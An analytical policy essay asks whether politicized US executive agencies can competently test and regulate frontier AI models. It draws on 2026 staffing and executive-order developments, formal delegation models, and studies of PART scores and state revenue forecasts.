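# Can Politicized Executive Agencies Competently Oversee Frontier AI?

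## What politicization means and who oversees frontier AI in the United States

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Since June 2026, under President Trump's Executive Order 14409, US officials have invited developers to show them these models before release. That same month, the government used export controls against one company's newest models. The White House has also drawn the government's model testers closer to it. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ended protection from dismissal for most heads of independent agencies. Can agencies under close political control test, judge and restrict these models well?

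### How an agency gets its people

A US president's team fills about 4,000 posts with political appointees, who normally leave when the president does. Roughly 1,300 of them, including cabinet secretaries and the heads of most large agencies, need a vote of the Senate. The rest, who include White House aides, secretaries' advisers and a layer of managers, do not. Some two million career officials work under these appointees. Agencies hire them on merit, and they stay when administrations change. Most government scientists and engineers are career officials.

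Posts also go unfilled. When a Senate-confirmed official leaves, a 1998 law lets the president install an acting head, normally for up to 210 days and longer while a nomination is pending. An acting head has most of the job's powers without Senate confirmation and is easy to replace. Acting leaders are common in the parts of government that deal with AI. When NIST (2025), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards laboratory, listed eight leaders for its advisory committee in June 2025, seven had "acting" in their titles. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks, went nearly 22 months without a permanent head before Trump nominated one in November 2026, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Trump nominates Palantir security chief Michael LoSapio to lead CISA*.

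The federal testing center, the small Commerce Department unit that evaluates frontier models, also lacks a permanent director. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Trump signed an order in September 2026 replacing the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), which is why several names below include "Super Intelligence". The center's last director resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, also became its acting head, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026).

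The center is part of the Commerce Department. Its head answers to the director of NIST, who answers to the Commerce Secretary, who answers to the president, and any of them can overrule the person below. In an independent agency, by contrast, Congress meant to shield the leaders from dismissal at the president's will, usually through for-cause removal protection, which allows dismissal only for stated reasons such as neglect of duty. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, was the standard example until *Slaughter*, a case about one of its own commissioners. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes the testing center as "an independent division" of Commerce, but that is true only in a loose sense, since no statute protects its head from dismissal.

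### What counts as politicization

Politicization means increasing political leaders' control over an agency by choosing, moving or removing its staff, or steering its findings, for the sake of loyalty or political advantage. The same act can be politicization or good management, depending on the reason for it. People often use the word more loosely, for any government decision they dislike.

The most familiar way to politicize an agency is through selection, when leaders fill a post with someone they trust politically and accept less skill in return. Trump's nominee for CISA runs security at the data company Palantir, and choosing a security executive for a security agency does not by itself politicize it. Removals can be ambiguous too. The testing center got a new director in April 2026 who was out within days, according to ABC News. Leaders may dismiss someone that quickly for being a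 bad hire or for being disloyal. Either reason may affect the remaining staff in much the same way, because they have seen how quickly a director can lose the job.

Leaders can also leave an agency's staff in place and move its decisions elsewhere. In October 2026 the administration planned to bring three senior officials of the testing center into the White House, to report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a story from The Information. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A plainer case comes from Commerce's export-control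 bureau. When BIS (2026) issued a rule on remote access to advanced AI chips that month, its press release, unusually, described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

Control of publication is harder to spot because outsiders may not notice what is withheld. The testing center stopped releasing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and by August members of Congress were asking why. Outsiders can still read how the center thinks testing should work. NIST is taking comments until February 22, 2027 on the center's draft guidance for measuring "uplift", the extra ability a model gives a person attempting a task. The White House's framework for testing frontier models, which officials finalized in August, was also still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains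 hidden*.

The remaining way to politicize an agency is through its budget. A leader who can't fire a team can cut its funding, and the team knows this when it writes up an unwelcome result. The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. A cut that followed an embarrassing finding would be evidence of politicization, but a small budget alone is not.

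Politicization is different from ordinary democratic direction, without which elections would change very little. In March 2026 NIST (2026) listed the center's focus areas, among them spreading AI through the US economy, tracking competition with China and protecting American AI from adversaries. Another president might have put bioweapons first, and voters elect presidents to make such choices. A rough test is whether an instruction concerns what the agency should do or what it should find. Telling it to test Chinese models first is direction, while telling it to report a lower score is politicization. The test is less clear when the agenda itself limits what the agency can find. A center that examined only foreign models, for example, would never find problems in a domestic company's models.

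One argument for keeping the testers close to the president is that nobody elected them, and their views on acceptable danger are not obviously better than anyone else's. Another is that agencies fight, and someone above them has to settle their disputes. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* described a clash in June 2026 in which Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. Some people also expect a center nearer to Trump to gain prominence and perhaps funding. The critics in the Associated Press report fear officials could alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. Both sides could be right, because supporters are mostly talking about decisions and critics about findings.

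### Four tasks

Overseeing a frontier model involves four jobs. The first is measuring what the model can do, which produces a technical finding. The second is judging the risk, meaning how much harm those abilities could cause under current conditions. The third is the release decision, in which the government chooses to allow, delay, restrict or withdraw the model. The fourth is enforcing that decision.

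Suppose a developer submits a new model under the June order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order concerns cyber abilities, so the evaluators set the model 40 simulated break-ins to computer networks. It completes 31, while the best earlier model completed 12. (These numbers are invented because the actual benchmark is classified.) Measuring this accurately takes considerable skill but no involvement from politicians. The evaluators must give the model suitable tools and enough attempts, or they will underrate it, and they must check that the answers were not in its training data, or they will overrate it.

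Experts can estimate what a result of 31 out of 40 means for a rural hospital, given that simulated networks may be easier to enter than real ones, criminals already have other tools, and some operators take months to install a security fix. But expertise does not settle how much danger is too much. The order gives both questions to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's code-breaking and signals-intelligence agency, who decides whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model" after consulting Cairncross, Kratsios, the CISA director and others. Judging risk therefore combines both kinds of question, and it is the task in which a political preference can most easily pass for a technical estimate.

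Suppose the NSA director designates the model. Under the voluntary framework, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other trusted partners, and the developer and the government choose those partners together. Any delay keeps defenders waiting for a tool that would help them find their own weaknesses, and it may let a foreign rival catch up. Weighing these things is properly political, and it is better done by someone voters can hold to account, provided that person starts from an honestly reported "31".

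If the developer releases the model early anyway, the order authorizes no penalty, and it expressly disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". An analysis in Just Security argued that the president could not lawfully have imposed such a requirement without an existing statute or a new law from Congress. The government can still put pressure on developers in other ways. Earlier in June, before the order's framework existed, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had imposed export controls on the AI company Anthropic, and its Fable and Mythos models were taken down. The Brennan Center (2026) called the ban chaotic and a possible preview of how the administration would regulate AI. By August, the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* was arguing that the framework was voluntary "in name only".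 Enforcement needs lawyers and investigators, with technical help to establish what a company did. Politicians may properly set the penalties and priorities, but it is an abuse to choose which company to pursue based on who its friends are.

The Anthropic episode also shows that oversight tasks can fall to people who are not equipped for them. Amazon raised safety concerns about Anthropic with Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing. Lutnick signed the letter. Axios reported that Chris Fall, then the testing center's director, was holding technical meetings in Washington.

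### Who does what in December 2026

In October, Trump added a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Vice President JD Vance and Bessent are also members, according to Carter (2026) in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. The force adopted its charter at a meeting on October 15, which started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI, but it discussed no new laws or rules there, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The period ends in mid-February 2027.

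| Body | Who leads it | Part in overseeing frontier AI | Main tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing center (CAISSI), in Commerce | Arvind Raman, acting | Evaluates commercial models; writes testing guidance | Measuring |
| Commerce Department | Howard Lutnick | Imposes export controls; the June order gives it only a consulting role, through NIST | Release, enforcement |
| NSA, in the Defense Department | Its director | Decides which models count as "covered"; helps build the classified cyber benchmark | Measuring, judging risk |
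| Treasury | Scott Bessent | Leads the benchmark and the voluntary framework jointly with the NSA and CISA; forms a clearinghouse for software flaws | Measuring, judging risk, release |
| CISA, in Homeland Security | No permanent director; nominee awaits the Senate | Shares that lead; directs the defense of civilian federal networks | Measuring, judging risk, release |
| White House cyber and science offices | Sean Cairncross; Michael Kratsios | Consult on the benchmark and on "covered" status; co-manage the testing center, according to press reports | All except enforcement |
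| Super Intelligence Force | Jay Clayton | Coordinates the rest; is building a system for labs to report incidents | Judging risk |

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* presents the center as industry's primary point of contact in the government for testing, but the June order never names it. The order mentions Commerce only among the bodies that the three leading agencies must consult. Evaluating AI models is not the main work of two of those agencies, the Treasury and CISA. The third, the NSA, has deep technical skill in cyber operations, but its work is secret, so few outsiders can check it.

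### What competence would look like

People who disagree about how strict AI policy should be can still, at least in principle, check whether an overseer meets each of four standards of competence. This is a more neutral test than whether one favors the overseer's decisions.

Accurate findings come first because the other tasks depend on them. If the government reports that a model cannot do something and ordinary users get it to do so within a month, the finding was wrong. Overstating what a model can do is also an error, and errors that all favor the same political or commercial interest are worse than the same number scattered at random. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, argued in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that nobody should accept AI's high-stakes outputs purely on faith in an institution. Nobody should accept a government's test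 scores on that basis either.

Reliability is the degree to which an agency treats like cases alike on the technical evidence, whoever holds office. An agency that applied a badly chosen threshold to every company would be reliable but inaccurate. If two developers each submit a model that completes 31 of the 40 break-ins under the same safeguards, and only the developer on bad terms with the White House has to wait, the agency is unreliable even though both scores were correct. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* described the approach in June 2026 as case-by-case interventions without clear rules. That doesn't prove unequal treatment, but it makes it very hard to detect because there is no rule to compare a decision with.

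An overseer must also be able to keep experts. Model evaluation is a new field, and the people who are good at it can work for the companies they would be testing. Whether they stay in government depends partly on pay and partly on whether they expect anyone to use their findings honestly. The relevant measures are departures, vacancies and the time it takes to fill a technical job.

Any tester will make mistakes with systems this new, so the last standard is whether an agency can correct its errors. Someone outside the chain of command needs to see enough of a finding to challenge it, and the agency needs to be able to revise its conclusions without disgrace. Publishing findings does much to make this possible. When results must stay classified, as some cyber results must, inspectors, congressional committees or cleared outside reviewers would have to check them instead.

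Reversibility is how easily a later government can undo a policy or its effects. It is separate from competence, but it affects how much harm a lapse does. A policy can be easier to undo than its effects. A new president can revoke an executive order on the first day in office but cannot recall a model whose developer has published it for anyone to download, and a testing team that breaks up in a few months may take years to rebuild.

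## What formal models predict about political control and expertise

The political scientist Terry Moe gave the classic defense of presidential control in "The Politicized Presidency" (1985). As Lewis (2009) summarizes the argument in *Revisiting the Administrative Presidency*, voters judge a president on the performance of the whole government, most of which the president neither designed nor staffed. Presidents can't easily rebuild the agencies, so they pull decisions into the White House (centralization) and put more loyal appointees into the agencies. Moe doubted that career officials would follow direction otherwise, and he thought presidents cared more about having a responsive staff than an effective one.

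Moe expected this of both Democrats and Republicans because they face the same incentives. If he is right, those incentives are enough to explain October's plan to move three testing center officials into the White House.

Democratic accountability is another argument for political control, since voters can punish a president at the next election but can't punish career staff. According to Lewis, research from the 1980s and 1990s largely supports Moe's premise that appointees move an agency's policies toward the president's.

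Moe's argument leaves open how much skill a president should give up to get a responsive agency. Researchers have tried to answer that question with formal models of delegation.

### When loyalty beats expertise

The standard model owes much to David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran's *Delegating Powers* (1999). Their version puts Congress in charge, but the model works just as well with a president. Policy outcomes are points on a line, with the president's preferred outcome at 0. An official chooses a policy x, and the outcome is x + ω, where ω stands for whatever the president doesn't know, such as how dangerous a new AI model is. On average ω is 0, and its variance, σ², measures how far off an uninformed choice is likely to be. The president's loss is the squared distance between the outcome and 0, so one big miss hurts more than several small ones.

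An expert sees ω before choosing x. If the expert's favorite outcome is b, the expert picks x = b − ω, which cancels ω and makes the outcome exactly b. The president loses b². A loyal official who shares the president's goals but can't see ω does best to pick x = 0, so the outcome is ω and the president's expected loss is σ².

Suppose σ² = 4. The president's loss is 1 with an expert whose b = 1 and 4 with the loyalist, so the president should keep the expert. With an expert whose b = 3, the loss is 9, and the loyalist is the better choice, even though the loyalist is guessing. The break-even point is b = 2, the square root of σ². A president who replaces experts with loyalists therefore isn't necessarily confused or corrupt.

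The president can also keep the expert and limit which policies the expert can choose. Let ω be either 2 or −2 with equal chance, which again gives a variance of 4, and take an expert with b = 2.5. Without limits, the average loss is 6.25. Now suppose the president allows only policies between −2 and 2. When ω is −2, the expert wants 4.5 but can only choose 2, and the outcome is 0. When ω is 2, the expert chooses 0.5, and the outcome is 2.5. The average loss is about 3.1, which is lower than the loyalist's 4. At b = 3, the president can do no better than to give the expert no choice at all, which leads to the same average loss of 4 as the loyalist.

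The ally principle is theorists' term for the advice to give power to people who share your goals. Gersen and Vermeule (2012), in *Delegating to Enemies*, treat it as an axiom of institutional design, then point to many real cases that break it. The principle holds only when all else is equal, and in the example above the ally knows less. A political appointee may not even be an ally. Lewis describes two streams in White House hiring, one to fill important posts and one to find posts for supporters. A campaign worker who gets a job as a reward may know little about the subject and may not share the president's views on it. If that official has b = 1 and doesn't know ω, the expected loss is b² + σ² = 5, which is worse than with either the loyalist or the expert with the same views.

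In the model, letting the expert report the facts and the president decide works only if someone can check the report. Suppose ω is really 2 and the expert has b = 3. The expert reports −1. The president believes it, sets x = 1 to cancel it out, and gets an outcome of 3, which is what the expert wanted. A president who expects this will stop trusting reports, including honest ones. So outsiders who can rerun a test are useful to a president who suspects the staff, as well as to critics who suspect the president.

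Every loss in the formal model is the president's. A president who wants to hear that a friendly company's AI model is safe will count an accurate warning as a loss. Even if the formal model shows that politicization benefits a president, it doesn't follow that the public benefits.

### Why officials bother to learn

In the delegation model, the expert's knowledge is given. Gailmard and Patty (2007), in *Slackers and Zealots*, instead model how officials come to have it. An official takes a government job and decides whether to make the effort to become an expert. After a first period, the official either leaves for better-paid work or tries to stay. Officials are either zealots, who care how policy turns out, or slackers, who care only about their pay.

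A simplified version of their condition for learning is p·v > c. Here c is the cost of acquiring the skill, v is what it is worth to the official to see that skill shape policy, and p is the chance that it will. (In the paper p is the chance of keeping the job, and the full condition also counts what the official gets done in the first period and what a successor might do instead.)

If v = 10 and c = 6, the threshold for learning is p = 0.6. The official learns at p = 0.9, where the expected return is 9, but not at p = 0.5, where it is 5. A drop in p from 0.9 to 0.7 doesn't change the official's decision, while a drop from 0.65 to 0.55 stops the official from learning, possibly before anyone has lost a job.

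An official who stays also gives up outside pay. If the forgone salary is g, the condition becomes p·(v − g) > c. The table shows the expected return when v = 10. The official learns only where the return is above 6.

| Chance that the skill shapes policy (p) | No pay gap | Pay gap of 2 | Pay gap of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.0 | 7.2 | 5.4 |
| 0.7 | 7.0 | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |

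With a pay gap of 2, the official needs a p above 0.75. With a gap of 4, even complete security (p = 1) isn't enough, because it returns only 6. Low pay therefore makes an agency more sensitive to political threats.

In Gailmard and Patty's model, officials develop expertise only when they have both secure jobs and some control over the policies they care about. If the testing center's staff had secure jobs but nobody used their results, they would have little reason to keep learning.

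In Gailmard and Patty's model, slackers never become experts, because they gain nothing from expertise. Everyone who learns and stays is a zealot, whose views usually differ from the politicians'. Gailmard and Patty call this "politicized competence", meaning experts with strong opinions of their own rather than appointees loyal to a president. Unless the experts happen to want what the politicians want, the government gets opinionated experts or none. This fits Moe's suspicion of career officials. It is also plausible for AI, since people who take a pay cut to test frontier models for danger probably worry about that danger more than the average voter does.

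In Gailmard and Patty's model, the legislature prefers a "regime of clerkship" to an expert bureaucracy when the work involves little uncertainty or when officials' views are very far from the politicians' views. Under clerkship, officials come and go, nobody invests in skill, and everyone follows instructions.

Combining the two models changes the advice about the expert with b = 3. Replacing that expert with a loyalist cuts the president's loss from 9 to 4, a gain of 5, but the expert's colleagues see the dismissal. Suppose it pushes their p below 0.6, and suppose two of the people who would otherwise have learned the job have b = 1. Because they stay uninformed, the president's loss from each of them is at least 4 instead of 1. That adds at least 6 to the president's losses, which is more than the gain of 5, although the added loss comes later, as the existing experts leave and nobody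 learns enough to replace them.

### Promises the next leader can break

A president could try to prevent this by promising to listen to officials who learn the job. But officials have to put in the effort first, and the president can break the promise afterwards. Economists call this a hold-up problem. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) argue that agencies can't write enforceable contracts that reward staff for performance, and politicians can't bind themselves to "forbearance from meddling".

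The leader who makes the promise may also leave before it has to be kept. An official might put the chance that the current team will use good evidence at 0.9, and the chance that the next team will do so at 0.6. If the skill is worth learning only when both do, p is 0.54, and the official won't learn it despite great confidence in the current leaders.

Companies can make the same calculation. A developer that prepares its models for government testing in return for predictable treatment is investing in a relationship that the next president can end. The June order's voluntary framework depends on promises of such treatment. How often presidents reverse their predecessors' policies is an empirical question, but expecting a reversal is enough to make a firm invest less now.

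The usual remedy is for leaders to limit their own power over officials. If the law bars a president from firing an official for an unwelcome finding, the official can believe the president's promise not to do so. Under this argument for insulation, politicians themselves get better information by giving up some control, even if experts are no wiser or more honest than they are. After *Slaughter*, Congress can no longer limit the president's power in this way for most agency heads.

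Moe's logic suggests why presidents rarely give up control voluntarily. They would lose the control themselves, while much of the benefit would go to successors, who may belong to the other party. In the example above, a president with one year left might reasonably take the gain of 5 and leave the loss of 6 to a successor.

But an agency that loses skill may also become harder to control. *Bureaucratic Capacity, Delegation, and Political Reform* (Huber and McCarty 2004) models governments whose agencies are bad at carrying out their own intentions. Officials in such agencies have less reason to follow instructions, because trying to comply means giving up more of what they want and succeeds less often. Suppose a testing agency must finish with each model within 30 days, and its staff want as much time as possible. A well-run agency whose schedule slips by at most two days can aim for day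 28. A badly run one whose schedule slips by up to 15 days has to aim for day 15, giving up half its testing time. If the slippage is large enough, the staff may decide that meeting the deadline isn't worth it.

So a president who trades skill for loyalty may end up with neither good information nor obedience. Lewis cites this work to argue that adding appointees can, on balance, reduce a president's control. Huber and McCarty also find that politicians in low-capacity systems are trapped, with little incentive to reform the bureaucracy.

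### Frontier AI in the models

AI looks like a case of high σ². Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that regulators can't gather the detailed, changing information that finely tuned decisions require, especially for fast-moving technologies such as AI. If σ² rises from 4 to 16, the expert with b = 3 becomes worth keeping, because b² = 9 is less than 16.

But Dickinson's point also counts against the experts, because a government scientist may not be able to see ω either. If the expert can remove only half of the uncertainty, the president's loss is 9 + 8 = 17, slightly worse than the loyalist's 16. The case for experts therefore depends heavily on how much of the uncertainty testing can remove. Evaluators can probably remove more of it when they measure what a model can do than when they judge the risk, so the case is strongest for measurement. Dickinson, however, would mostly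 leave new technologies to general law, developed by the courts, rather than to new rules and regulators.

Gailmard and Patty's model concerns skills that are worth more inside government than outside it. Much of an AI evaluator's skill is portable, and outside pay is probably high for evaluators, who can leave to work for the developers. The outside market therefore already gives them a reason to learn portable skills, and the problem is keeping people rather than training them. Cameron and his colleagues likewise find that the right policies on pay and promotion differ a good deal between agencies whose expertise has value in the private sector and agencies whose expertise has little. The model better fits skills such as knowing how classified threat reports bear on a test result, or how federal networks are set up in practice. If political pressure stops people at the testing center from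 learning, it will probably stop them from learning these skills first.

AI skills may also go out of date quickly, although how quickly is a guess. If a testing method is useful for half as long as the official expected, v drops from 10 to 5. Even at p = 0.9, the return is then 4.5, and the official doesn't learn the method unless the cost of learning it has also fallen. But if a skill lasts only a year, the next president matters less, because the official needs to trust only the current one. If AI skills age this fast, lifetime tenure is worth less to an AI tester than to a dam inspector, and pay, good tools and a say in this year's decisions are worth more.

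### What the data can test

Nobody can observe b or σ² directly. A president can defend almost any dismissal by saying that the official's views were too far from the administration's, and no one can refute that with the delegation model alone. The model's predictions are easier to test across different kinds of agencies. Replacing experts with loyalists should do more damage where the work is uncertain and technical than where it is routine. Officials who expect leaders to ignore them should put less effort into learning, and researchers can check this with surveys of federal managers. The damage should also be delayed, because existing experts keep their knowledge until they leave, so good results in the first year after a purge would be weak evidence about the eventual damage.

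Moe's theory implies that more appointees should bring an agency closer to the president's wishes, while Huber and McCarty's implies that this effect should stop, and perhaps reverse, once the agency is too weak to carry out instructions.

The models simplify a good deal. In Gailmard and Patty's model, officials answer to one legislature, which can't punish them for the results of their decisions, while real agencies answer to the president, Congress and the courts at once. Most research has studied centralization and politicization separately or informally, according to *A theory of presidential centralization with politicization* (2025), which models the two together formally. The White House has used both on AI, so predictions from a model of only one may be misleading.

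Some staffing data partly fit the delegation model. Lewis compared the share of managers who were political appointees in 2000, under Bill Clinton, with the share in 2004, under George W. Bush. As the model predicts, the share rose most in liberal agencies, where Bush had most reason to expect disagreement. But it also rose more in conservative agencies than in moderate ones, even though a president seeking only control would have had the least need for extra appointees in conservative agencies. Lewis attributes this to patronage, since conservative agencies were the easiest places to find jobs for Republican supporters.

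The same pattern makes the harm harder to measure. Presidents send appointees to agencies they already distrust, and some of those agencies may have been performing badly beforehand. A simple comparison could therefore make the appointees appear responsible for problems that predate them.

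## Performance scores, surveys and staffing records of US agencies

From 2002 to 2008 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, used its Program Assessment Rating Tool (PART) to grade almost every federal program from 0 to 100. Political scientists have used these scores to compare programs under political appointees with programs under career officials. The career officials' programs scored higher, usually by about five points. Whether the appointees caused that gap depends on how OMB made the scores and how presidents decide which programs get appointees.

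### How OMB graded a program

An OMB examiner and agency officials answered 25 to 30 yes-or-no questions about each program, such as whether its purpose was clear. The answers produced four grades. According to *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (Lewis 2007), the grade for results counted for half of the total score, purpose and design for 20 percent, management for 20 percent and planning for 10 percent. An agency that disagreed with its examiner could appeal to more senior OMB officials.

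Scores varied widely. In the round for the 2006 budget, a land-purchase program at the Bureau of Indian Affairs got about 14, and a National Science Foundation program that supports polar research got about 95. By the end, OMB had graded 1,016 programs once each. The average score was 67, with a standard deviation (roughly the typical distance from the average) of 18.

### The gap between appointees and career managers

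John Gilmour and David Lewis made the first comparison, using the 234 programs that OMB graded in its first round. Programs under Senate-confirmed appointees scored close to 10 points lower than programs under members of the Senior Executive Service. The Service is a corps of 7,000 to 8,000 managers who rank between Senate-confirmed officials and the ordinary civil service. But presidents give some of its jobs to appointees, and Gilmour and Lewis could not separate those appointees from the career managers.

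Lewis's 2007 paper did separate them. It covers 614 programs and 242 bureau chiefs, the officials who run the bureaus that house the programs. About a quarter of the chiefs were career managers.

| | Career managers | Appointees in the Senior Executive Service | Senate-confirmed appointees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had worked in the bureau before running it | 71% | 37% | 25% |
| Average time in the post | 38 months | 17 months | 20 months |
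| Had managed in the private or nonprofit sector | 4% | 52% | 46% |
| Had worked in the White House | 0% | 11% | 8% |
| Average PART score | 69.6 | 58.7 | 63.5 |

Senate-confirmed appointees ran programs with budgets about five times as large as those of career managers, so the raw averages are not a fair comparison. Lewis used regression to compare programs of the same type and similar size. He also controlled for the number of programs OMB had graded in each bureau, which party held the presidency when the program began, and whether the parties shared power at that time. Appointees' programs still scored 5 to 6 points lower than those run by career managers. Near the bottom of the range, that is the difference between the 5th and 10th percentiles.

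The results section counts for half of the score but accounts for about 70 percent of the raw gap between career managers and Senate-confirmed appointees.

Lewis then looked for a cause by comparing managers' experience, education and time in the post instead of whether they were appointees. Chiefs who had worked in the bureau before running it scored 4 to 6 points higher. Each extra 10 months in the post was associated with a score 2 to 2.5 points higher, although the benefit faded after seven to ten years. Business experience and advanced degrees, which appointees were more likely to have, made no measurable difference.

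Experience and tenure could account for most of the gap. Career managers were 46 percentage points more likely to have worked in the bureau, which would account for about 2 points. They had also served 18 months longer, which would account for roughly another 2, allowing for the benefit of tenure fading over time. These point estimates are rough arithmetic from Lewis's results, not figures he reports. If they are right, a president could close much of the gap without giving up any appointments, by choosing people who already know the bureau and will stay.

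Political experience helped with purpose and design, the section on whether a program has a clear aim that OMB accepts. Managers who had worked in Congress, the White House or public management elsewhere scored 8 to 15 points higher on it. Moe would expect this, since he thought appointees were there to turn a president's wishes into clear programs. But the section counts for only a fifth of the total, and political experience did not help with planning, management or results.

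Gallo and Lewis, in *The Consequences of Presidential Patronage for Federal Agency Performance*, asked whether it matters why an appointee got the job. They found biographies for the managers of 977 of the 1,016 programs. Performance scores averaged 73 for programs under career managers, 69 for those under most appointees, and 55 for those under people who had worked on George W. Bush's campaign. With controls, appointees' programs scored about 5 to 7 points lower than career managers' programs, and the programs of campaign or party workers scored another 9 to 13 points lower. Together, the two differences are almost a full standard deviation.

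The figure for campaign workers rests on only eight managers, who ran 57 programs between them, or 16 managers if former party staff are counted. Gallo and Lewis also tried a looser definition that covered any appointee whose link to the campaign had appeared in a newspaper. On that definition, the extra gap was about 8 points when they left out programs nominally run by cabinet secretaries, who don't manage programs day to day, but it almost vanished when they included those programs. It also shrank to between 4 and 6 points, and became hard to distinguish from chance, when they compared managers within the same department. Patronage appointees may have damaged their departments, or presidents may have sent them to departments that were already weak.

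In this larger set of programs, it is still fairly clear that career managers' programs scored higher than appointees', but less clear that Lewis's explanation is right. Previous work in the bureau no longer made any difference to scores. Another year in the post added only about 0.7 points, whereas the 2007 estimates imply 2.4 to 3 points for managers early in their tenure.

### Doubts about the scores

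The Bush White House created the Program Assessment Rating Tool (PART), and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which works for the president, assigned the scores. Gallo and Lewis found that programs in agencies with a liberal reputation, such as the Departments of Labor and Education, scored 4 to 8 points lower than programs in conservative agencies, such as the Department of Defense. The conservative agencies may have had better programs, or OMB may have graded them more kindly. Scores from a Democratic administration might have settled the question, but the Obama administration dropped PART.

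Political bias of this kind would create a false gap between appointees and career managers only if it also depended on who ran the program. Lewis replies that a White House that wanted to cheat would have favored its own appointees, so the true gap may be larger than 5 points. This is a good answer to the charge of deliberate cheating, but a weaker one to the worry that OMB examiners, most of whom are career officials themselves, may have found it easier to deal with career managers who knew what an examiner wanted to see.

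Many of the executives who dealt with PART doubted its scores. The Survey on the Future of Government Service, which went to 7,448 appointed and career executives in 2007 and 2008, asked career executives involved in the process whether the scores reflected real differences between programs in their agency. About 18 percent said they generally or almost always did, 27 percent said they sometimes did, and about 37 percent said they rarely did or had no connection to real performance. The rest didn't know.

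Gallo and Lewis responded by repeating their analysis on the 591 programs in agencies where more than half of these executives thought the scores reflected real differences at least some of the time. The gap between appointees and career managers grew from about 5 points to nearly 7, so the least trusted scores did not cause it.

The same check also weakened the evidence for insulating agencies from political control. In the 2007 data, programs whose chiefs served fixed terms scored 11 to 12 points higher than others, about twice the appointee gap. The advantage was about 5 points in the larger data set and close to zero among the more trusted scores.

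PART scores may also have reflected how much effort agencies put into the paperwork. According to *Administrative Reform, Political Ideology, and Bureaucratic Effort* (Lavertu, Lewis and Moynihan 2012), OMB put the burden of proof on the agency, so a good program could score badly if nobody assembled the evidence. Some programs raised their scores by putting more work into their answers and changing little else. Executives in liberal agencies reported more agency effort on PART than executives in conservative agencies did, whatever the executives' own politics. This was partly because liberal agencies were smaller, had more reviews to complete and ran more regulatory programs.

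A manager who has spent years in a bureau knows where the records are and which colleague can explain them. That knowledge would raise a PART score even if the program worked no better than others. The size of the gap in the results section is some reassurance that the scores also reflect performance, but agencies had to document their results too.

The remaining problem is that presidents don't assign managers at random, as the staffing figures for 2000 and 2004 showed. Lewis's *Web Appendix for "Testing Pendleton's Premise"* reports several checks. The gap grew when he compared programs within the same department. It also grew when he left out programs created while Democrats held both the presidency and Congress, though it should have shrunk if Republican appointees had wanted some programs to fail.

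He also ran an instrumental-variables test, which relies on something that affects who runs a program but has no other effect on its score. He used the political circumstances in which each program began, such as whether the country was at war, and the timing of OMB's review. The test gave no sign that his original estimates were biased. However, in his main results, programs created under divided government scored about 4 points lower than others. The circumstances in which a program began may well affect its score in ways unrelated to who runs it, which makes the test less convincing.

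OMB graded each program only once, so even with these checks, nobody can compare the same program's score under an appointee and under a career manager.

### State revenue forecasts

A revenue forecast resembles an AI evaluation more closely than a PART score does, because it is a technical finding with political consequences. Its accuracy is also easy to measure once the state has collected the money.

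Krause, Lewis and Douglas (2006), in *Political Appointments, Civil Service Systems, and Bureaucratic Competence*, compared revenue forecasts by the executive branch in the 50 US states with actual revenue from 1987 to 2002. The average error was 7.1 percent. States differed in how they chose budget directors and hired budget staff. In about half of the cases the governor alone chose the director, while in 6 percent a department head did so without needing the governor's approval. In about three-quarters of the cases the budget office hired its staff through a merit system, while in the rest the director could hire outside it.

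Krause and colleagues expected a mixture of the two systems to work best because politicians and career forecasters have different biases. Politicians like high forecasts, which make room for tax cuts or new spending. Career forecasters tend to guess low because they get blamed when the money runs out. If a political director supervises merit staff, or a director chosen by a department head supervises staff hired outside the merit system, the two biases might partly cancel out.

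The table shows the average error, in percent, that their main model implies for each arrangement. (They report the merit-staff figures, and the others follow from the same estimates.)

| Who chooses the budget director | Merit staff | Staff hired outside the merit system |
|---|---|---|
| The governor alone | 5.9 | 10.4 |
| The governor, with a check, or a similar shared arrangement | 5.3 | 9.5 |
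| A department head, without the governor | 7.7 | 6.5 |

The pattern fits the theory, but only part of it is statistically strong. When the governor alone chose the director, merit staff cut the error by about 4.5 percentage points, a result very unlikely to be chance. When staff came from outside the merit system, directors chosen by a department head did better than those chosen by the governor, but this result weakened a lot when Krause and colleagues left out Texas. The other two predictions concern budget offices independent of the governor at both levels. These offices did slightly worse than the mixed ones, but the differences could easily be chance.

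The safest conclusion is that merit-hired staff improve forecasts under a politically chosen boss. It is less certain that an office needs one. This is moderately good news for the testing center, because political leadership need not make its results unreliable if merit-hired staff produce them.

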